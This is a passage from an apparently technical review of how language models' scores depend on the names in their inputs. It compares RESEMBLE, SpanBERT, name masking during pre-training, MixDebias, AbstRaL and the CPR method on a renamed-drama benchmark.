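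The results of Długosz and colleagues suggest that a few models may have relied on memory. Gemma2-9B lost 7.9 points on the new versions when the prompt contained the standard worked examples, but less than a point when the examples had a more structured layout. The maths model Mathstral showed the same pattern, and number size didn't explain the loss for either model. The only explanation they see is that these models reproduce patterns from their training data, though they acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to prompt format could look much the same. A fairer test would draw new numbers from ranges that include the original ones, as Ivanova and colleagues propose, and compare the results with those on new problems of equal difficulty.

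### Worst and best names for current models

None of these tests on models from 2025 and 2026 compares all three of worst-case, best-case and random names. The drama test uses two fixed name maps, the data-cleaning test uses a few invented sets of names, and Kutakh's test uses about ten random versions of each maths problem, which also change the numbers. These tests can show an average loss, but they don't search for the name that lowers or raises the score most on each item.

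The missing experiment would not be very large. Testing 50 names on each of the 508 drama questions would require 25,400 answers, or 76,200 with the options in three orders. The maths problems would need no new runs if the names-only results had been saved for every problem. The 50 versions of each template already amount to a search with B = 50, so the worst-case score counts the problems a model solved in all 50 versions, and the best-case score counts those it solved in at least one.

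## What happens to the scores when the model or its input is changed

If a change to a model or its input makes the scores depend less on names, that change can suggest where the dependence came from. Researchers have tried adding familiar names when the model runs, hiding different parts of the text in pre-training, and fine-tuning the model to rely less on names.

### Adding standard names when the model runs

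RESEMBLE, a method that Balasubramanian and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no retraining. It also runs the model with one or three standard names in place of the name in the text, then combines the predictions. For a text x, the steps are:

1. Run the model on x to get a probability P(y | x) for each possible answer y.
2. Find names of the relevant type with an automatic tagger. Let c be the tagger's confidence that it has marked them correctly.
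3. Put each of M standard names in place of the original and run the model on the new texts x₁ to x_M.
4. Flatten the first prediction, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. This means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The researchers used T = 2 and left the predictions for the standard names as they were.
5. Compute the following score for each answer, where P_T is the flattened probability, and choose the highest:

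score(y) = (1 − c) · P_T(y | x) + c · [P_T(y | x) · P(y | x₁) · … · P(y | x_M)]^(1/(M + 1))

The first term covers the possibility that the tagger is wrong, in which case only the original text counts. The second is the geometric mean of all the predictions, which is low if any version of the text makes the answer unlikely.

Suppose a model gives a pair of sentences a 30% chance of being paraphrases with the original company name and an 80% chance when Microsoft replaces it. The tagger's confidence is 0.9.

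| | Paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Original name, flattened | 0.396 | 0.604 |
| Microsoft | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Geometric mean of the last two rows | 0.563 | 0.348 |
| Score | 0.546 | 0.373 |
| Score, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.594 | 0.406 |

The model alone would have answered "not a paraphrase", but RESEMBLE answers "paraphrase".

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the standard names as ones on which the model does well in validation data. In practice, they used common English names such as John and Mary Jones for error correction. For coreference, they used George Bush, Bill Clinton and Ehud Barak, the three people who appear most often in the training data. Famous names are risky for coreference because substituting Bush into a document that already mentions him would give two people the same name.

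The table shows the scores for BERT alone and then with RESEMBLE, using one standard name.

| Test set | Paraphrase, companies | Error correction, persons | Coreference, persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.80 → 85.16 | 50.93 → 51.81 | 76.47 → 76.87 |
| Worst-case | 79.90 → 82.71 | 36.51 → 47.09 | 60.91 → 68.31 |
| Best-case | 90.03 → 86.91 | 58.32 → 55.38 | 87.85 → 82.60 |
| Worst-best spread | 10.13 → 4.20 | 21.81 → 8.29 | 26.94 → 14.29 |
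| Random, mean | 85.53 → 85.48 | 49.96 → 51.47 | 76.37 → 76.78 |
| Random, standard deviation | 0.54 → 0.50 | 1.05 → 0.70 | 1.04 → 0.75 |

The spread shrank by about half or more on every task, while the original scores rose by less than a point. Using three standard names worked little better than using one.

### Why the spread narrows automatically

A simpler method would replace every company name with Microsoft and ignore the original prediction. The model would then receive the same text whichever name the tester tried. If the tagger found every name, the spread and the random-substitution deviation would both be zero, even for a model that depends heavily on names. In the earlier example of 200 items, the worst-case score of 75% and the best-case score of 88% would both become the score with Microsoft, which would be about 84% if Microsoft is a typical name.

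RESEMBLE only partly removes the effect of names. Suppose the tagger is certain (c = 1) and the model gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "paraphrase" with the standard name. Because of the flattening, the name in the text can reverse this answer only if it produces odds of more than 4², or 16, to 1 against "paraphrase". With three standard names that each give 4 to 1, it would need odds of more than 4,096 to 1. Even so, the spread with three names was still 3.9 points for paraphrase detection and 12.8 for coreference. The remaining spread probably comes from names that the tagger missed or was unsure about, and from texts on which the model is extremely overconfident.

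The narrower spread is therefore no evidence that BERT makes better use of context. Its parameters haven't changed, so without the extra step it would be just as sensitive to names as before. The mean over random names is more informative, because standardising the names doesn't automatically raise it. This mean stayed the same for paraphrase detection and rose by 0.4 points for coreference and 1.5 for error correction. The last gain is nearly four standard errors, so it is probably real for these sentences. It could mean that the model corrects sentences about John slightly better than sentences about people with unfamiliar names, or that combining two predictions gives better results than using one.

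The worst-case and best-case figures for RESEMBLE are also in some doubt. Balasubramanian and colleagues write that they tested it on datasets generated by their search algorithm, which suggests that they reused the name sets found for the unmodified model. If so, a new search on RESEMBLE could find names that lower its coreference score below 68.31, the reported worst case.

The random copies provide a check because no search chose their names. If RESEMBLE made half of the name-dependent items stable and left the rest unchanged, the spread and the variance (the square of the deviation) should both halve. The spread fell by 47% and the variance by 48% in coreference, and by 62% and 56% in error correction, so the results for these two tasks seem to depend much less on the name. In paraphrase detection, the spread fell by 59% and the variance by only 14%, but ten copies are too few to measure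 such a change precisely.

More consistent answers can be useful whatever their cause, but the method suits only tasks in which the name is irrelevant to the answer.

### Learning to predict whole phrases

BERT was pre-trained to predict single word pieces, so it could often complete a name from the pieces still visible. SpanBERT was pre-trained to predict whole stretches of text, partly from the words on either side. If predicting single pieces made BERT's handling of names fragile, SpanBERT should handle them better.

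Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this on two tasks and concluded that SpanBERT was slightly more accurate but no more robust. Their robustness figures favour it a little, though. For paraphrase detection, the spread was 7.5 points instead of 10.1, and stability was 89.9% instead of 86.8%. For coreference, the spread was 24.4 points instead of 26.9, and stability was 16.2% instead of 12.9%. But the stability gains amount to only seven sentence pairs and seven documents. Each gain is about one standard error if we treat the two models' results as independent, and another training run might have reversed both gains.

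Yan and colleagues found a much clearer advantage in reading comprehension. The table shows how many points each model lost compared with its score on the original names.

| Dataset | BERT, database names | SpanBERT, database names | BERT, random strings | SpanBERT, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| SearchQA | 19.3 | 15.3 | 45.9 | 31.7 |
| TriviaQA | 23.0 | 16.0 | 48.0 | 27.2 |

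The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Yan and colleagues measured an average loss, whereas the worst-best spread measures how much results vary among the new names. A question that a model gets wrong with every new name adds to the average loss but not to the spread. In the 2020 experiments, BERT's mean score with random names nearly matched its original score, so SpanBERT had almost no average loss to reduce.

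The names and tasks also differed. Fortune 500 company names are far more familiar than a string such as "Uqlcs", and in reading comprehension the model had to pick out the renamed answer itself, which is closer to what SpanBERT was pre-trained to do.

Even with the same measure and the same kinds of names, SpanBERT's advantage on SQuAD was only half a point. It was large only on the two datasets in which software had matched the answers to passages, and models seem to learn to rely on names from those datasets. SpanBERT's pre-training may therefore help mainly when models learn this reliance from the fine-tuning data. Comparing both measures on the same questions would test this explanation, and five renamed copies of each question are already enough to calculate a spread for B = 5.

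Using a larger model did not help. With database names on TriviaQA, the large version of BERT lost 23.7 points and the large SpanBERT lost 15.9, almost the same as the smaller versions. More pre-training data was not enough either. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text than BERT, but with random strings on SearchQA it scored 21.0 and BERT scored 23.6.

### Hiding names during pre-training

Yan and colleagues then trained SpanBERT further before fine-tuning it. They used the same books and Wikipedia text it was originally pre-trained on, so no gain could come from new material. In each version of the experiment, they hid 15% of the text for the model to guess, but how they chose the hidden parts differed between versions. In the version designed for names, they hid a random name half of the time and a random stretch of text the other half.

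| Hidden during the extra training | SearchQA, database names | TriviaQA, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.9 | 51.9 |
| Single word pieces | 57.0 | 48.1 |
| Whole words | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| Stretches of text | 57.9 | 54.1 |
| Names and stretches of text | 59.3 | 55.5 |

Hiding ordinary stretches of text raised the TriviaQA score by 2.2 points and hiding names raised it by 3.6, so about 1.4 points of the gain are due to names, the same as on SearchQA. The TriviaQA scores varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, and the researchers note that some of the gains are not statistically significant. On SQuAD, the extra training slightly lowered the scores, with or without new names.

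All four versions had the same text and the same amount of training, and the versions trained to guess larger units scored higher on TriviaQA when random strings replaced the names. This supports the idea that SpanBERT's advantage comes from guessing whole phrases. But even the best version scored about 24 points below SpanBERT's result with the original names, so this kind of pre-training solves only a small part of the problem.

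### Training on substituted names

A more direct approach is to change the names in the fine-tuning data. He and colleagues did this for relation extraction with a method called MixDebias. During training, it replaces the names in a sentence with others of the same type and runs the model on both versions. If P and P′ are the two sets of probabilities for the possible relations, the training adds the penalty

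(β/2) · [KL(P ‖ P′) + KL(P′ ‖ P)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ; β sets the strength of the penalty. A second component gives less weight to sentences in which the names alone seem to reveal the relation. An older method, Debiased Focal Loss, uses only this kind of weighting. The table shows the LUKE model's F1 on TACRED with the original names and with the new names in the DREB benchmark.

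| Training method | Original names | New names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.82 | 44.40 | 26.4 |
| Debiased Focal Loss | 65.04 | 48.48 | 16.6 |
| MixDebias | 69.93 | 62.44 | 7.5 |

Debiased Focal Loss narrowed the gap by 9.9 points, but 5.8 of these came from a lower score on the original names, so the narrower gap overstates the improvement. MixDebias raised the score with new names by 18 points and lowered the original score by less than one point. For the model IRE, the score with new names rose from 50.94 to 70.02, and the original score also rose slightly.

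This is much better evidence of a change in the model than RESEMBLE's narrower spread. A model that always answered "no relation" would satisfy the penalty, but its F1 score would be zero. The replacement names in training came from the training set, whereas those in the test came from Wikidata, so the benefit extends to names from another source. The model must now be finding the relation in the rest of the sentence more often. Fine-tuning can therefore remove most of the dependence on names in this task, although this doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the dependence.

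He and colleagues report one set of new names per dataset, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between sets. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, pursue the same aim by compressing the information the model receives about each name. They also test the method on replacements of the same type, and report the best results to date on general, financial and biomedical data.

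### Training on altered maths problems

Experiments with maths problems do report a deviation, but the training concerns numbers more than names. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, replaced the numbers in each problem with symbols and trained models to write the solution as equations, which a separate program then solved. They tested the models on 50 versions of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the means and standard deviations were:

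| What changes between versions | Ordinary prompting | AbstRaL |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 87.5 (2.1) | 86.7 (1.8) |
| Numbers only | 84.4 (2.6) | 86.9 (1.3) |
| Names and numbers | 82.4 (3.2) | 86.2 (2.3) |

AbstRaL halved the deviation when only the numbers changed. Much of this reduction is automatic, as in RESEMBLE, because two versions with different numbers become almost the same text once symbols replace the numbers. The names stay in the text, and the deviation for names fell by only 0.3 points, about one standard error. Changing the names had also not lowered the model's average score from the 87.0 it got on the original problems. AbstRaL therefore does little to reduce the effect of names in this model, although the result for names and numbers together might suggest otherwise.

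Gao and colleagues ran the untrained model themselves, which is important for such comparisons. When Długosz and colleagues repeated the original GSM-Symbolic tests, the drops in score for individual models differed from the published ones with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. A method compared with someone else's baseline could easily appear to have removed a drop that never occurred in the new set-up.

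A higher average can also reduce the deviation without any special effect on names. If a model with independent errors improves from 75% to 85% on 100 problems, its binomial standard deviation falls from 4.3 to 3.6 points. *Reason from Future* (2025) uses backward reasoning to guide a model's forward reasoning. On 50 altered versions of the maths problems, this gave Llama3-8B-Instruct higher and more tightly clustered scores than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. The higher average could explain part of the tighter clustering.

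Training on difficult versions may be more effective than training on easy ones. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for hard versions of maths problems by changing one name, number or other detail at a time. They kept the versions on which the model's internal activity differed most from its activity when it solved the problem correctly. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on these versions than on the original problems, compared with 2.2% lower on random versions.

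Llama-3.1-8B was then fine-tuned on versions of the maths problems that it had got wrong. On problems from other templates, its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of these versions and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. The test problems also came from the search, so they were harder than a random sample. Because names, numbers and other details changed together, the names may have contributed little to the improvement. None of these maths experiments includes worst-case and best-case scores for names alone, before and after training.

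### CPR and the renamed drama

The model that kept its accuracy in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* was not trained on substituted names. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 338 worked explanations based on expert commentary. Each explanation covers the evidence in the scene, whether the speaker's emotion matches the polite wording, what each listener understands, and the speaker's intent, and then gives the answer.

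They then repeated a cycle called CPR, for Compress, Probe, Replenish:

1. **Compress.** The model answers each training question six times. Reinforcement learning makes its better answers more likely, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and smaller rewards for correctly judging the emotion and the listeners.
2. **Probe.** The model answers each question another 16 times. The researchers look for questions on which its most probable answer is wrong but its sampled answers are right more often than guessing would explain.
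3. **Replenish.** The model trains on the expert explanations again, with two or four times the usual weight on those questions.

On the benchmark's public multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 67.0%. Renaming the characters hardly changed the trained model's accuracy but lowered the untrained model's by 3.7 points.

This is surprising because the training scenes feature the same characters under their original names, which could have made the model more dependent on those names. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to infer a speaker's intent from the dialogue and the relationships between the characters, which the renaming left unchanged.

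The result has other possible explanations. The renamed scenes still give each character's rank and relationships, so a model trained on the same cast might recognise a consort without her name. The model may also have trained on other lines from the same episodes, because the renaming test uses the public questions rather than the hidden test set, whose episodes the researchers kept out of training.

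Tests on other material give some evidence that the model learned a more general skill. Without further training, CPR scored higher than the untrained model in all six evaluations of sarcasm and implied meaning in Chinese and English. The gains were 0.6 to 6.0 points, compared with 30 points on the drama, so much of what the model learned may be specific to that series.

As with the other models in this test, some changes may have cancelled out in the totals. Given CPR's scores, the spread between its worst-case and best-case scores across the three versions could be anywhere from about 1 point to more than 20.
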